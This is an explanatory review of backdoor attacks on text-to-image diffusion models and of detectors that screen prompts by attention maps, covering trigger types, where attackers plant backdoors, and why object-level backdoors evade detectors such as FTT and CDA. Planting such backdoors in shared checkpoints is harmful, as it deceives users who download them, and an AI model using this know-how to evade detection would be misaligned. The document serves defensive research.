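# Detecting backdoors in text-to-image diffusion models with attention patterns and trigger inversion

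## How a text-to-image model is backdoored and what a defender can inspect

A text-to-image diffusion model turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker has planted in the model. The model works normally until its input contains a trigger, and then it produces a target that the attacker chose. The trigger can be a word, a phrase or a single unusual character. The target can be anything from a small logo in the corner to an explicit image in response to an innocent request. Researchers had studied backdoors in image classifiers for some years before Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022), in *Rickrolling the Artist*, planted the first ones in a text-to-image model.

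Few users can afford to train a text-to-image model, so they download a checkpoint (a file of finished weights) from a sharing site such as Hugging Face. An attacker can take a popular checkpoint, alter it and upload the result under a similar name or address. *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (Truong, Dang and Le, 2024) gives the open publication of models as one of two main reasons why diffusion models are exposed to attack. The other is that their training data comes from open sources and may already contain poisoned examples.

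Someone still has to put the trigger into a prompt. Sometimes the attacker does this to make a deployed service produce pictures that its filters would otherwise block. Struppek and colleagues also point to prompt-improvement tools, which could insert a strange character while rewriting a user's text. If the trigger is an ordinary word, users will type it themselves. Tests in *BlackMirror* (2026) used "latte" as the trigger for a picture of a hacker.

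### From prompt to picture

When a user types "a boat on a lake" into Stable Diffusion 1.x, the open model used in most of this research, the software first converts the text to lower case and splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words). It then adds a marker at each end, the last being the end-of-sequence (EOS) token, and pads the sequence to a fixed length. A text encoder called CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with their captions, turns each token into a vector. In CLIP, the EOS token's vector serves as a summary of the whole prompt.

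During training, the developers gradually added noise to real images until only noise remained, and taught a network, the UNet, to predict the noise so that it could be subtracted. To make a new image, the software starts with random noise and applies the UNet repeatedly, usually in about 50 passes called denoising steps. These steps run on a compressed version of the image to save computation, and a decoder expands the final result into pixels.

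At each step the UNet receives the half-cleaned image z, the step number t and the encoded prompt c. It makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt ∅, and the software exaggerates the difference between them:

ε̃ = ε(z, t, ∅) + s · (ε(z, t, c) − ε(z, t, ∅)), with s ≥ 1.

A larger s ties the picture more closely to the text. It also means that a trigger in the prompt has only one route to the image, through c. (Some attacks put their trigger in the starting noise instead, and for those the prompt is irrelevant.)

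The early steps of generation have the most influence on the finished picture. In *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*, Zhai, Li and colleagues switched prompts partway through a 50-step generation, with the trigger in only one of the two prompts. The picture followed the first prompt, even when that prompt was used for fewer than half of the steps.

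Text and image meet inside the UNet, in layers that perform cross-attention. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, write the central quantity as

M = softmax(QKᵀ/√d).

Q holds one vector for each region of the image, and K holds one vector for each token of the prompt. The product QKᵀ scores how well every region matches every token, and dividing by √d, where d is the length of the vectors, keeps the scores in a workable range. The softmax turns each region's scores into positive weights that sum to one across the tokens. The layer then uses these weights to mix a second set of token vectors, V, into that region. Three learned matrices produce Q, K and V.

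A token's cross-attention map is its attention weights arranged in the shape of the image. The map for "boat" should be bright where the boat is forming and dark over the water. A prompt of L tokens produces L maps at every step, so the maps record how each token's influence changes as the image is generated. The weights for each region add up to one, so when a trigger gains weight in a region, the other tokens lose the same total amount there. In some backdoored models, the trigger also makes the other tokens' maps resemble its own. Researchers first detected triggered prompts using this effect, called assimilation.

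This description applies to the Stable Diffusion 1.x models. Stable Diffusion 3.5 replaces the UNet with a transformer, and Zhai and colleagues could not run one well-known attention-based detector on it because the detector needs the UNet's attention maps. A good score on version 1.4 or 1.5 is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on a model with a different design. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) includes tests on newer models, covering the larger SDXL and version 3.5 as well as version 1.5.

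### Where attackers plant the backdoor

An attacker can interfere at nearly any stage of this process. Rickrolling the Artist, the 2022 attack, changes only the text encoder. Its best-known trigger is the Cyrillic о, which looks the same as the Latin o but has a different Unicode number and reaches the encoder as a different token. When the Cyrillic letter appears in "boat", the altered encoder outputs the vectors for a quite different description, and the unmodified UNet draws the singer Rick Astley. Struppek and colleagues put as many as 32 such backdoors into one encoder. The attacks still worked, and the encoder's accuracy on an ordinary image-recognition test fell only slightly.

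*VillanDiffusion* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2023) leaves the encoder untouched and instead puts the backdoor in a LoRA adapter, a small file of weight changes that users load on top of a base model. The trigger is a word, such as "mignneko" or "anonymous", and the target is one fixed picture. Leaving the encoder untouched limits the attacker, because if the trigger word hardly changes a caption's encoding, the image network cannot distinguish triggered captions from clean ones, and the target starts to appear for both. "Anonymous" worked well with a set of face descriptions but badly with a set of Pokémon captions, where it changed the encoding too little.

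According to Wang and colleagues, EvilEdit needs no training or data because the attacker directly edits the projection matrices in the model's cross-attention layers. The trigger is a phrase, such as "beautiful cat". This kind of trigger is difficult for a defender because both words are common and neither is meant to activate the backdoor alone.

In BadT2I, the attacker fine-tunes the image network on poisoned examples. Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, mostly used a zero-width space as the trigger, an invisible character that still reaches the encoder. They also tried a phrase of common words, "I love diffusion". In the first version, parts of the phrase could set off the backdoor. A revised version responded only to the full phrase at the start of the prompt.

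The same experiments show that a backdoor is much easier to remove when the defender knows the trigger. The backdoor still worked after 10,000 steps of ordinary further training, such as a user might do to adapt the model. When Zhai and colleagues included the trigger in that training, in its original position and with clean pictures, the backdoor quickly disappeared. It faded much more slowly when they placed the trigger at random positions.

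Personalisation attacks exploit tools that let users teach a model a new subject from a few pictures by binding a new word to it. An attacker can use the same tools to bind a trigger to the wrong thing. In an attack by Huang and colleagues, the words "* car" produce a Chow Chow. *Backdooring Textual Inversion for Concept Censorship* (2023) uses textual inversion, in which the new word is a learned vector that can be shared as a tiny separate file.

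The list of attacks is still growing. The 2026 tests include a second attack through LoRA adapters, with the trigger "cool car". To evade detectors, other attackers have moved the trigger into the grammar of the sentence, so that no single word reveals it.

### When the trigger decides the whole picture, and when it does not

A backdoor's target can matter more to a defender than its location in the model. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, distinguishes five kinds of target: a fixed image, a patch stamped onto the picture, an added object, a replaced object and a changed style. Only the fixed image always discards what the user asked for. One form of the Rickrolling attack also discards the request, by swapping the entire prompt for a hidden one, while the other keeps it and adds an attribute, such as turning the picture black and white.

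Many detectors assume trigger dominance, meaning that a trigger determines the whole image regardless of the rest of the prompt. When the backdoor's target is a whole image, the backdoored model returns roughly that image for every prompt that contains the trigger. A defender who changes the other words and finds that the output barely changes can conclude that something is wrong.

With a partial target, the backdoored model returns an image close to G(p′), where p′ is the user's prompt with one thing altered. For example, BadT2I can turn "a dog sits in an opened overturned umbrella" into a cat in an umbrella. If the prompt has a cardboard box instead of the umbrella, the cat will sit in a box. By the attacker's design, the remaining words affect the image as they would in a clean model.

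The attention maps show the same split. Zhai and colleagues plotted the trigger's attention map in three BadT2I models. For the patch target, attention was concentrated where the patch appeared. For the dog-to-cat target, it was concentrated on the features that distinguish a cat (the nose, whiskers and ears), and for the style target it spread over the whole image. A few sample maps are weak evidence on their own, but these match what one would expect from each target.

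The later paper on neuron activations, which introduced a detector called NaviT2I, provides better evidence. It measured how far the network's internal state shifted when an ordinary word was blanked out in 500 triggered prompts. The state hardly shifted in models with Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion backdoors, but it did in models with BadT2I and EvilEdit. The paper also tested UFID, a detector that varies the prompt and checks whether the pictures stay too much alike. UFID's AUC is the chance that it ranks a random triggered prompt as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so guessing would give 50%. It was 95.7% and 99.9% against two VillanDiffusion backdoors, 47.6% against BadT2I's invisible character and 42.7% against EvilEdit.

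These measurements of UFID come from a competitor. The divide is also less sharp than the assumption suggests. Against Rickrolling, UFID scored nearly the same when the target was a whole prompt (72.9%) as when it was only an attribute (69.1%). Struppek and colleagues had already noticed that their whole-prompt backdoor sometimes left traces of the original request in the picture, so even where dominance holds, it is a matter of degree.

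### What the defender has, and what is missing

How much a defender can inspect depends on how they got the model. A customer of a hosted service can only send prompts and look at the images. *BlackMirror* is a detector for this situation. Someone who has downloaded a checkpoint also has the weights, and can read every attention map and internal activation at each denoising step. Even fewer defenders have access to the training data or the training run. That access would let them search for poisoned examples or use a training procedure that resists them, but it belongs to whoever trained the model, who may well be the attacker if the checkpoint came from a stranger.

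The downloaded checkpoint is the usual case in this literature, and it leaves the defender in an odd position. They can look at everything in the model and do not know what to look for. Knowing neither the trigger nor the target means, in full, that the defender does not know

- whether there is a backdoor at all, or how many;
- which characters, words or structure activate it, how long the trigger is, and where in the prompt it must stand;
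- what it produces, or whether that replaces the picture or only a part of it;
- which component the attacker changed.

The defender has the model and, typically, a small set of prompts they believe are harmless. The attacker chose the trigger and the target and has no reason to disclose either. Comparing the model file with the official release helps only if the file is presented as an exact copy, because a legitimate fine-tune also differs from the original.

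Partial knowledge of an attack changes what a defender needs to inspect. A defender who worries about one kind of target, such as nudity, can screen the generated images for it without looking for triggers. One who suspects look-alike letters can scan prompts for non-Latin characters, although Struppek and colleagues expect that to fail against emoji and acronyms. But a researcher who uses triggered prompts to set a detector's threshold relies on information a real defender lacks. Zhai and colleagues criticize an earlier detector for this, and set their own threshold using only the scores of clean prompts.

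Checking whether a new model makes good pictures is close to useless for detecting a backdoor. Chou and colleagues assume a victim who checks picture quality and accepts the model if it is high enough. The standard measure of quality, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones, and lower is better. In the BadT2I study, the clean model scored 12.97 and the backdoored versions scored between 12.75 and 13.44, so some scored slightly better than the clean model.

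Specialised checks work at one of two levels. An input-level check judges each prompt while the model is in use. It doesn't need to know what the trigger might be, only to find some sign that the model is responding strangely to the prompt. But it can't detect a backdoor until someone submits a triggered prompt, so it can't help someone decide whether to deploy a model. A model-level check examines the model itself before any attack. It usually has to search for the trigger, and *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026) cites the size of the space of possible triggers as a main obstacle for existing defences. Papers use these labels inconsistently. Lin and colleagues use "model-level" for methods that remove a backdoor, and they include T2IShield, a detector that others treat as input-level.

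### How to read the scores

Suppose a tester runs an input-level check on 100 triggered prompts and 100 harmless ones, with these invented results:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered prompts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless prompts | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The false alarm rate is the share of harmless prompts that the check flags, here 10 in 100, or 10%. Recall is the share of triggered prompts that it catches, here 80%. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that contain a trigger, here 80 in 90, or 88.9%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 2 × 80 / (2 × 80 + 10 + 20), or 84.2%. A check that flagged every prompt in this test would have an F1 score of 66.7%.

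F1 depends on the mix of prompts. Both the NaviT2I paper and *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* test on equal numbers of triggered and harmless prompts, but triggers would presumably be rare in real use. If the 100 triggered prompts arrive among 9,900 harmless ones, the same check raises 990 false alarms. Precision drops to 7.5% and F1 to 13.7%, while accuracy, the share of all prompts judged correctly, rises from 85% to 89.9%.

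AUC covers all thresholds and does not depend on the mix of positive and negative cases, so it is a fair way to compare two checks. It cannot be calculated from the table, which records only one threshold. AUC can also overstate how useful a check is, because it includes performance at thresholds that would produce an intolerable number of false alarms.

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the target. It doesn't measure how well a defender's check works. In BadT2I, the rate reached 98.8% for a patch, but 73% for a replaced object and 75.7% for a style. Rates from different papers are hard to compare because researchers judge success differently. Zhai and colleagues trained classifiers, Chou and colleagues measured the distance to the target image, and Lin and colleagues used GPT-4o.

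A low success rate also makes detection scores harder to interpret. If a prompt contains the trigger but the picture comes out normal, it is unclear whether a check that lets the prompt pass has made a mistake. For EvilEdit and the personalisation attack, NaviT2I kept only triggered prompts on which the backdoor had worked. This is defensible, but it may make the test easier. The same paper uses the abbreviation FAR for how often the backdoor activates on a harmless prompt, not for false alarms. This rate is 7% for BadT2I's sentence trigger.

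A model-level check uses the same four counts, but it counts whole models instead of prompts. The tester needs a separate backdoored or clean model for each case, so a percentage can be based on very few models.

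## Screening prompts by how similar their attention maps are

The earliest input-level check for text-to-image models looks for assimilation, the resemblance that a trigger creates between the tokens' attention maps. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T2IShield*, reported the effect and built two detectors on it. The defender runs each incoming prompt through the downloaded model and measures how much the tokens' maps differ from one another. (T2IShield also has a procedure for finding the trigger in a flagged prompt and disabling it.)

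### What assimilation looks like

The paper's example is the prompt "blonde man with glasses near beach". Without a trigger, each word has a distinct map. Wang and colleagues then added a trigger to the prompt, using the Cyrillic letter Ѵ in a model with a Rickrolling backdoor and the word "latte" in one with a VillanDiffusion backdoor. In both cases, the maps of all the words took on a common structure.

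With Rickrolling, the tokens' attention maps matched in both shape and brightness. With VillanDiffusion, they shared a shape, but some were brighter than others, so they looked more like the maps from a harmless prompt.

Wang and colleagues suggest that this happens because both attacks force the model to draw fixed content whatever else the prompt asks for. If the target is a picture of a hacker, the trigger has to suppress the other tokens so that the word "beach" no longer produces a beach. They offer this explanation as an intuition and do not test it separately.

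The attention formula shows how a backdoor could make tokens' attention maps similar. All tokens share the same queries Q and differ only in their key vectors in K, so two tokens with identical keys get identical maps. If one token's scores exceed another's by the same amount in every region, the softmax turns that difference into a constant ratio, and the two maps have the same shape but different brightness. A backdoor that makes the tokens' keys more alike would therefore produce roughly what Wang and colleagues saw, whether the attacker had changed the text encoder or the image network.

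### FTT: one number for the spread

Both detectors first average each token's map over the 50 denoising steps. This leaves one map per token and discards information about when the attention moved.

The simpler detector, Frobenius Norm Threshold Truncation (FTT), then computes

F = (1/L) Σᵢ ‖Mᵢ − M̄‖_F.

Here Mᵢ is the averaged map of token i, M̄ is the mean of all L maps, and ‖·‖_F is the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences across all cells. F is the average distance between a token's map and the mean map. FTT flags the prompt if F is below 2.5.

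A toy example with three tokens and maps of only four cells shows what F measures:

| Case | Map 1 | Map 2 | Map 3 | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0.82 |
| Assimilated | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1, 0) | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1, 0) | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0) | 0.06 |
| Same shape, different brightness | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1, 0) | (0.4, 0.05, 0.05, 0) | (0.2, 0.025, 0.025, 0) | 0.23 |

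In the harmless case, the mean map is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0). The first map differs from it by (⅔, −⅓, −⅓, 0), whose norm is √(6/9), or about 0.82. The other two maps are the same distance from the mean, so F is also about 0.82. The last row imitates VillanDiffusion, and its F falls between those of the other two rows.

These values are on a different scale from those of real maps, and a threshold of 2.5 would flag all three rows. In a real map, the squared differences add up over many more cells (256 in the 16 × 16 maps the same group used a year later). The toy maps also don't follow the rule that each region's weights add up to one across the tokens.

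To choose the threshold, Wang and colleagues computed F for 3,000 triggered and 3,000 harmless prompts. The values for triggered prompts formed two peaks, a low one from Rickrolling and a higher one from VillanDiffusion, and overlapped considerably with those for harmless prompts. A threshold of 2.5 gave the best average F1 over the two attacks. FTT needs no training, but choosing its single threshold required labelled triggered prompts.

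Wang and colleagues also balanced prompt lengths in this sample. Length probably matters because a longer prompt divides the same total attention among more tokens, which could lower F even without a trigger.

### CDA: how the maps differ

F records how far the maps lie from their mean and nothing about the way in which they differ. Covariance Discriminant Analysis (CDA) keeps some of that information. It treats the maps of one prompt as a set of small pictures, an idea borrowed from research on classifying image sets, and works in five steps:

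1. Flatten each averaged map into a list of numbers, one per cell.
2. Shorten each list to k = 20 numbers by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the maps vary most. Most cells of an attention map are close to zero, so 20 numbers can hold much of the useful variation.
3. Compute the covariance matrix of the shortened lists Sᵢ, whose mean is S̄: C = (1/(L − 1)) Σᵢ (Sᵢ − S̄)(Sᵢ − S̄)ᵀ. This is a 20 × 20 table of how much each number varies from token to token and which numbers vary together. Its size is the same for a short prompt and a long one.
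4. Take the matrix logarithm. If C = UΣUᵀ, where Σ holds the variances along the main directions of C and U holds the directions themselves, then log C = U log(Σ) Uᵀ.
5. Apply linear discriminant analysis to the result. This standard method learns, from labelled examples, the weighted sum that best separates triggered prompts from harmless ones.

The logarithm is there because variances can't be negative, so subtracting one covariance matrix from another may not give a valid covariance matrix. Taking the logarithm removes this restriction, so a linear method can work on the result.

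The toy example shows what the covariance adds. The harmless maps vary in two independent directions, with a variance of 0.5 in each. The maps with the same shape and different brightness are scaled copies of one another, so they vary in only one direction, with a variance of about 0.10. For FTT these are simply a larger and a smaller spread. CDA can also use the fact that the second set contains only one shape. (A variance of zero has no logarithm, so a working program must avoid zeros, for example by replacing them with a tiny positive number.)

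Under CDA, the triggered prompts from both attacks formed a single peak and overlapped with the harmless prompts much less than under F. Setting k = 20 again gave the best F1. Wang and colleagues reason that using fewer dimensions loses useful features, while using more adds noise.

### Detection results

The experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4. The training data were the 3,000 triggered prompts, with eight different triggers, and the 3,000 harmless ones. The test data were another 3,000 of each, with eight new triggers and new targets. The harmless prompts came from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts written by real users. These were the results on the test data, in per cent:

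| Detector | Attack | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTT | Rickrolling | 92.5 | 97.8 | 95.0 |
| FTT | VillanDiffusion | 66.1 | 95.8 | 78.0 |
| CDA | Rickrolling | 96.6 | 85.8 | 90.8 |
| CDA | VillanDiffusion | 80.2 | 95.0 | 86.9 |

Averaged over both attacks, F1 is 88.9% for CDA (the figure in the paper's abstract) and 86.5% for FTT. CDA's average is higher only because it did better on VillanDiffusion, where the maps have the same shape but differ in brightness. On Rickrolling, it did worse than FTT and missed about one triggered prompt in seven.

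Wang and colleagues report precision but not the false alarm rate. When a test has equal numbers of triggered and harmless prompts, the false alarm rate is recall × (1 − precision) / precision. If the test was balanced for each attack, as the totals suggest, FTT flagged about 8% of harmless prompts in the Rickrolling models and about half in the VillanDiffusion models. CDA flagged about 3% and 24%, respectively.

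FTT's false alarm rate also varied with the trigger. On the same assumption, it was about 32% in the test with "kitty" and 64% in the test with "mignneko". A filter that rejects half of all honest requests is unusable in a service, even with an F1 of 78%.

The gap between false alarm rates of 8% and one half is odd, because FTT used the same threshold throughout and harmless prompts contain no trigger. Either the two sets of harmless prompts were different, or the models treated harmless prompts differently. The second explanation is plausible, since fine-tuning the VillanDiffusion adapters on face pictures may have changed the attention maps of ordinary prompts as well. If so, a threshold chosen on one checkpoint may raise far more false alarms on another.

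Using new triggers in the test is a sensible precaution, but both the training and the test data came from the same two attacks. An appendix therefore reports what happened when Wang and colleagues fitted each detector on one attack and tested it on the other. For FTT, fitting only means choosing the threshold. The figures are F1 scores in per cent:

| Detector | Fitted on | Tested on Rickrolling | Tested on VillanDiffusion |
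|---|---|---|---|
| FTT | Rickrolling | 96.7 | 77.5 |
| FTT | VillanDiffusion | 94.7 | 76.9 |
| FTT | Both | 95.0 | 78.0 |
| CDA | Rickrolling | 93.0 | 79.0 |
| CDA | VillanDiffusion | 79.7 | 81.5 |
| CDA | Both | 90.8 | 86.9 |

CDA performs worse on attacks it was not trained on. After training on VillanDiffusion alone, it detected only 67.6% of the Rickrolling prompts. FTT seems to transfer almost perfectly, which Wang and colleagues consider an advantage.

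However, FTT's errors change a lot with the threshold. With the threshold chosen on Rickrolling, FTT caught 71.0% of VillanDiffusion's triggered prompts with a precision of 86.4%, which implies false alarms on about 11% of harmless prompts. With the threshold chosen on VillanDiffusion, it caught 98.2% with a precision of 63.3%, which implies false alarms on about 57% of harmless prompts. The two F1 scores differ by only 0.6 points, so they give a defender almost no basis for choosing between the thresholds.

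Neither detector adds much computation. On an RTX 3080 graphics card, generating one image took about 14 seconds. FTT then took 9 milliseconds and CDA took 36. Training CDA took less than a second. But both detectors average over all 50 steps, so the defender must generate nearly the whole image before knowing whether to reject the prompt. This suits a service that would have generated the image anyway and can withhold it at the end.

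### Why object-level backdoors escape

VillanDiffusion and the version of Rickrolling that swaps the whole prompt both replace the entire image. If assimilation occurs because the trigger must stop the other words from affecting the image, it should be weak or absent when the attacker wants those words to keep their effect.

In *Fine-grained Prompt Screening*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues plotted the attention maps for four attacks. Under Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion, the maps within a prompt were highly consistent with one another. Under EvilEdit and the personalisation attack, the maps looked like those of a clean prompt, except that the trigger's map corresponded to the target object.

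In the EvilEdit example, "beautiful cat" produces a zebra, but the picture still shows it "walking among people", as the prompt specified. To draw the people in the right place, the model needs a separate attention map for "people", which the attacker has no reason to suppress.

Suppose the three harmless maps in the toy example belong to "cat", "people" and "street", and the backdoor replaces the cat with a slightly longer zebra. The map for "cat" changes from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0) and the other two stay the same, so F falls from 0.82 to 0.78. A threshold high enough to catch this would also flag any harmless prompt whose maps overlap a little.

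Another difficulty is that the changed map looks normal on its own, since a clean model would produce much the same map for the word "zebra". The word and the object don't match, but FTT and CDA only compare the maps with one another, so neither checks for this mismatch.

Xu and colleagues also measured the effect on detection by training six models for each attack and testing each model on 300 triggered and 300 harmless prompts. T2IShield's F1 was 87.7% on Rickrolling, 73.7% on VillanDiffusion, 36.0% on EvilEdit and 20.4% on the personalisation attack. Its precision on EvilEdit was 47.2%, so more than half of the prompts it flagged were harmless, which is no better than picking prompts at random from a balanced set. Xu and colleagues were promoting their own detector, but their scores for the two whole-image attacks are not far below the original ones, so a faulty copy of T2IShield is unlikely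 to explain the low scores on the other two.

A comparison within a single attack gives better evidence for the cause. Zhai and colleagues tested both forms of Rickrolling, which differ mainly in whether the target is a whole prompt or only a style. With the style target, FTT's AUC dropped from 95.4% to 50.3%, or chance, while CDA's dropped from 94.1% to 80.2%. This suggests that a style backdoor still leaves some trace in the maps, which the covariance detects but the average distance does not.

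The same experiments included a version of BadT2I that alters only a patch of the image. Across EvilEdit, the personalisation attack and this version of BadT2I, FTT scored between 48.7% and 63.0% and CDA between 57.8% and 70.7%. CDA's better scores are well above chance, but even at its best it ranks a triggered prompt above a harmless one only about seven times in ten, which is not reliable enough for screening prompts.

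BadT2I and EvilEdit need no special effort to evade these detectors, because they change one part of the picture and leave the rest to the user's prompt. An attacker might want that anyway, since a picture that mostly follows the prompt is less likely to arouse suspicion. BadT2I dates from 2023, a year before T2IShield, so its designers cannot have had these detectors in mind. Wang and colleagues concede in a 2025 paper that FTT and CDA fail on both attacks, but researchers still use both detectors as baselines, as in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*.

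## Following attention through the denoising steps and under scaling

FTT and CDA don't use the timing of attention changes during generation. Wang and colleagues used this timing in their 2025 paper to build a detector called Dynamic Attention Analysis (DAA). A later detector, SET, from *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (April 2026), disturbs the attention and measures how the model's response changes. Both DAA and SET aim to catch backdoors such as EvilEdit and BadT2I, whose averaged attention maps look normal.

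### The slow EOS token

DAA tracks the attention map of the EOS token. Compared with the average for the other tokens' maps, this map usually changes faster in a harmless prompt and more slowly in a triggered one.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect with 1,500 triggered and 1,500 harmless prompts for Rickrolling. At each step they took the change in the EOS map, subtracted the average change in the other maps, and plotted the result in two dimensions. The points for triggered prompts lay close together and moved little from one step to the next, while those for harmless prompts were more spread out.

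They suggest that in a harmless prompt, attention starts on the EOS token and gradually shifts to the words that matter. A backdoor pushes the model towards a fixed pattern, so attention leaves the EOS token more slowly. They didn't test this explanation directly, but they did check whether the EOS token is special. The average AUC fell from 86–88% to 64–67% when they based the score on the start-of-sequence token instead, and to 64–68% when they used the average over all tokens.

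Rickrolling is a favourable attack for this illustration because it retrains the text encoder. This alters the EOS vector, so an anomaly at that token is likely. An attack that changes only how the image network draws a dog is less likely to cause one there.

### DAA-I: comparing speeds of change

The simpler version, DAA-I, treats each token's map separately. It first measures how far token i's map moves in one step:

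dᵢ(j) = ‖Mᵢ(j+1) − Mᵢ(j)‖_F.

It then compares the EOS token with the average d̄ of all the other tokens and adds up the differences over a short window:

DAA-I = Σⱼ [d_EOS(j) − d̄(j)], for j from t to t + s.

Wang and colleagues set t = 3 and s = 2, so the sum covers three changes. The detector flags the prompt if the sum is at or below a threshold of 0.00048.

For a small example, take an EOS map of only four cells. If every cell falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the map has moved by √(4 × 0.1²) = 0.2. With invented values for the remaining changes, the calculation looks like this:

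| Change | Harmless: EOS | Harmless: others | Difference | Triggered: EOS | Triggered: others | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3 to 4 | 0.20 | 0.12 | +0.08 | 0.06 | 0.12 | −0.06 |
| Step 4 to 5 | 0.15 | 0.10 | +0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| Step 5 to 6 | 0.10 | 0.08 | +0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| Sum | | | +0.15 | | | −0.15 |

The triggered prompt scores below the threshold and the harmless one scores above it. Because the threshold is so close to zero, the detector in effect tests whether the EOS map changed faster than the others. In the real data, most triggered prompts scored below zero and most harmless ones scored above it.

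Subtracting the average removes differences that affect all tokens equally. This helps when one prompt produces more movement than another, but it can also hide a backdoor. If a backdoor halved the speed of every map in the harmless example, the sum would be +0.075 and the prompt would still pass.

### DAA-S: a network of maps

The maps are not independent, since the tokens compete for the same attention. The second version, DAA-S, therefore treats each token's map as a node in a graph and connects every pair of nodes. The weight of a connection depends on the distance dᵢⱼ between the two maps at that step, again measured with the Frobenius norm:

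Wᵢⱼ = (d_max − dᵢⱼ) / (d_max − d_min).

The most similar pair of maps gets a weight of 1 and the least similar pair gets 0. Each node also has a state xᵢ, a number that changes over time according to a differential equation. Wang and colleagues write the equation with matrices, but for one token it amounts to

dxᵢ/dt = γᵢxᵢ + c Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ(xⱼ − xᵢ).

The first term makes the state decay towards zero, because every γᵢ is negative. The second pulls it towards the states of the tokens whose maps resemble its own, and c sets the strength of this pull. In the experiments, c was 1, and γ was −10 for the EOS token and −1 for all others, so the state of an isolated EOS token decays ten times as fast as that of any other isolated token. A standard numerical solver computes the states. The final score has the same form as DAA-I, but uses the change in xᵢ instead of the distance the map moved. The window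 starts at t = 1 with s = 5, and the threshold is 0.0015.

To illustrate the equation, suppose that two words and an EOS token all have states that start at 1, and that the similarities stay fixed. If the two words' maps resemble each other and the EOS map resembles neither, then by time 1 the words' states have fallen to 0.37 and the EOS state almost to zero. By the end of the window all three are close to zero, so the words have lost about 0.37 during the window and the EOS token almost nothing. The score is therefore about 0.37.

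Suppose instead that the EOS map resembles the maps of both words, but the two word maps do not resemble each other. The EOS token's state then stays slightly higher, and its influence lowers the states of the words. At time 1, the EOS state is 0.035 and the word states are 0.177, which gives a score of about 0.14. In this example, a closer resemblance between the EOS map and the word maps makes the prompt look more suspicious.

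The attention maps affect the equation only through the similarities W, so DAA-S relies on the same general kind of evidence as T2IShield but follows it over time. DAA-S cannot use the overall spread that FTT measures, because the scaling always stretches the weights from 0 to 1, however similar the maps are as a group.

Wang and colleagues also prove that the system is stable, meaning that its states always settle down. The proof requires every γᵢ to be negative, which is a setting they chose. Because the result holds for any prompt, it doesn't help establish that triggered prompts behave differently from harmless ones.

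### How DAA compares with the older detectors

For each attack, Wang and colleagues trained six backdoored versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used prompts from four of them to choose DAA's settings and thresholds, and prompts from the other two to test it. Most of the test triggers were therefore new, but they came from the same attacks. The split is even weaker for BadT2I, because all six models have the same zero-width space in the trigger and differ only in the objects they swap, such as a dog for a cat or a tiger for a zebra.

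The harmless prompts are the triggered ones with their triggers removed. This is sensible because both groups cover the same subjects, so a detector can't succeed by recognising a topic. But some triggers are odd strings, such as "tq dog" for EvilEdit, which might disturb the attention even in a clean model. Including harmless prompts with typos or rare names would have helped to rule this out.

The dataset also excludes failed attacks. It keeps a triggered prompt only if CLIP and BLIP, another model that compares pictures with text, both score the generated picture as closer to the backdoor's target than to the prompt. After filtering, the five-attack dataset has 6,500 triggered and 6,500 harmless prompts.

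The current version of the paper (version 3, December 2025) covers six attacks and reports an average F1 of 79.27% and an average AUC of 86.27% for DAA-S. VIPL (2025), the research group behind the paper, repeats these averages in its announcement that a leading computer vision journal had accepted it. An earlier version covered five attacks and reported averages of 79.49% and 87.67%. If the scores for those five did not change, the AUC of DAA-S on the sixth attack must be about 79%.

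The following breakdown comes from the five-attack version. Each cell gives the F1 score and then the AUC, in per cent:

| Detector | Rickrolling | VillanDiffusion | EvilEdit | BadT2I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTT | 96.9 / 100.0 | 80.0 / 88.9 | 7.8 / 57.1 | 22.2 / 59.9 |
| CDA | 97.6 / 99.6 | 88.0 / 95.8 | 1.7 / 64.5 | 0.0 / 50.3 |
| UFID | 81.8 / 98.3 | 65.7 / 99.4 | 19.7 / 53.1 | 5.2 / 70.1 |
| DAA-I | 95.7 / 98.1 | 95.2 / 99.2 | 75.3 / 78.1 | 50.0 / 60.4 |
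| DAA-S | 99.0 / 99.8 | 96.5 / 99.5 | 74.8 / 80.2 | 60.5 / 61.3 |

(The fifth attack, IBA, uses sentence structure as its trigger.)

Averaged over all five attacks, DAA-S beats FTT by 38 points in F1 but by less than 8 in AUC. Much of the F1 gap probably comes from how the thresholds were set. DAA's thresholds were fitted to triggered prompts from the same five attacks, whereas FTT kept its old threshold of 2.5, CDA used a model trained earlier, and UFID's threshold came from 3,000 harmless prompts. AUC is therefore the fairer comparison here.

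On EvilEdit, DAA-S scores about 80% by that measure, compared with 57% for FTT and 64% for CDA. This is a real improvement, but still far below what a service would need to reject prompts automatically.

DAA-S still performs close to chance on BadT2I. Its AUC is 61.3%, barely above FTT's 59.9% and below UFID's 70.1%. Its F1 is 60.5%, lower than the 66.7% that flagging every prompt would achieve. In Wang and colleagues' plots, the scores for BadT2I and EvilEdit prompts resemble those for harmless prompts more than the scores for other triggered prompts do.

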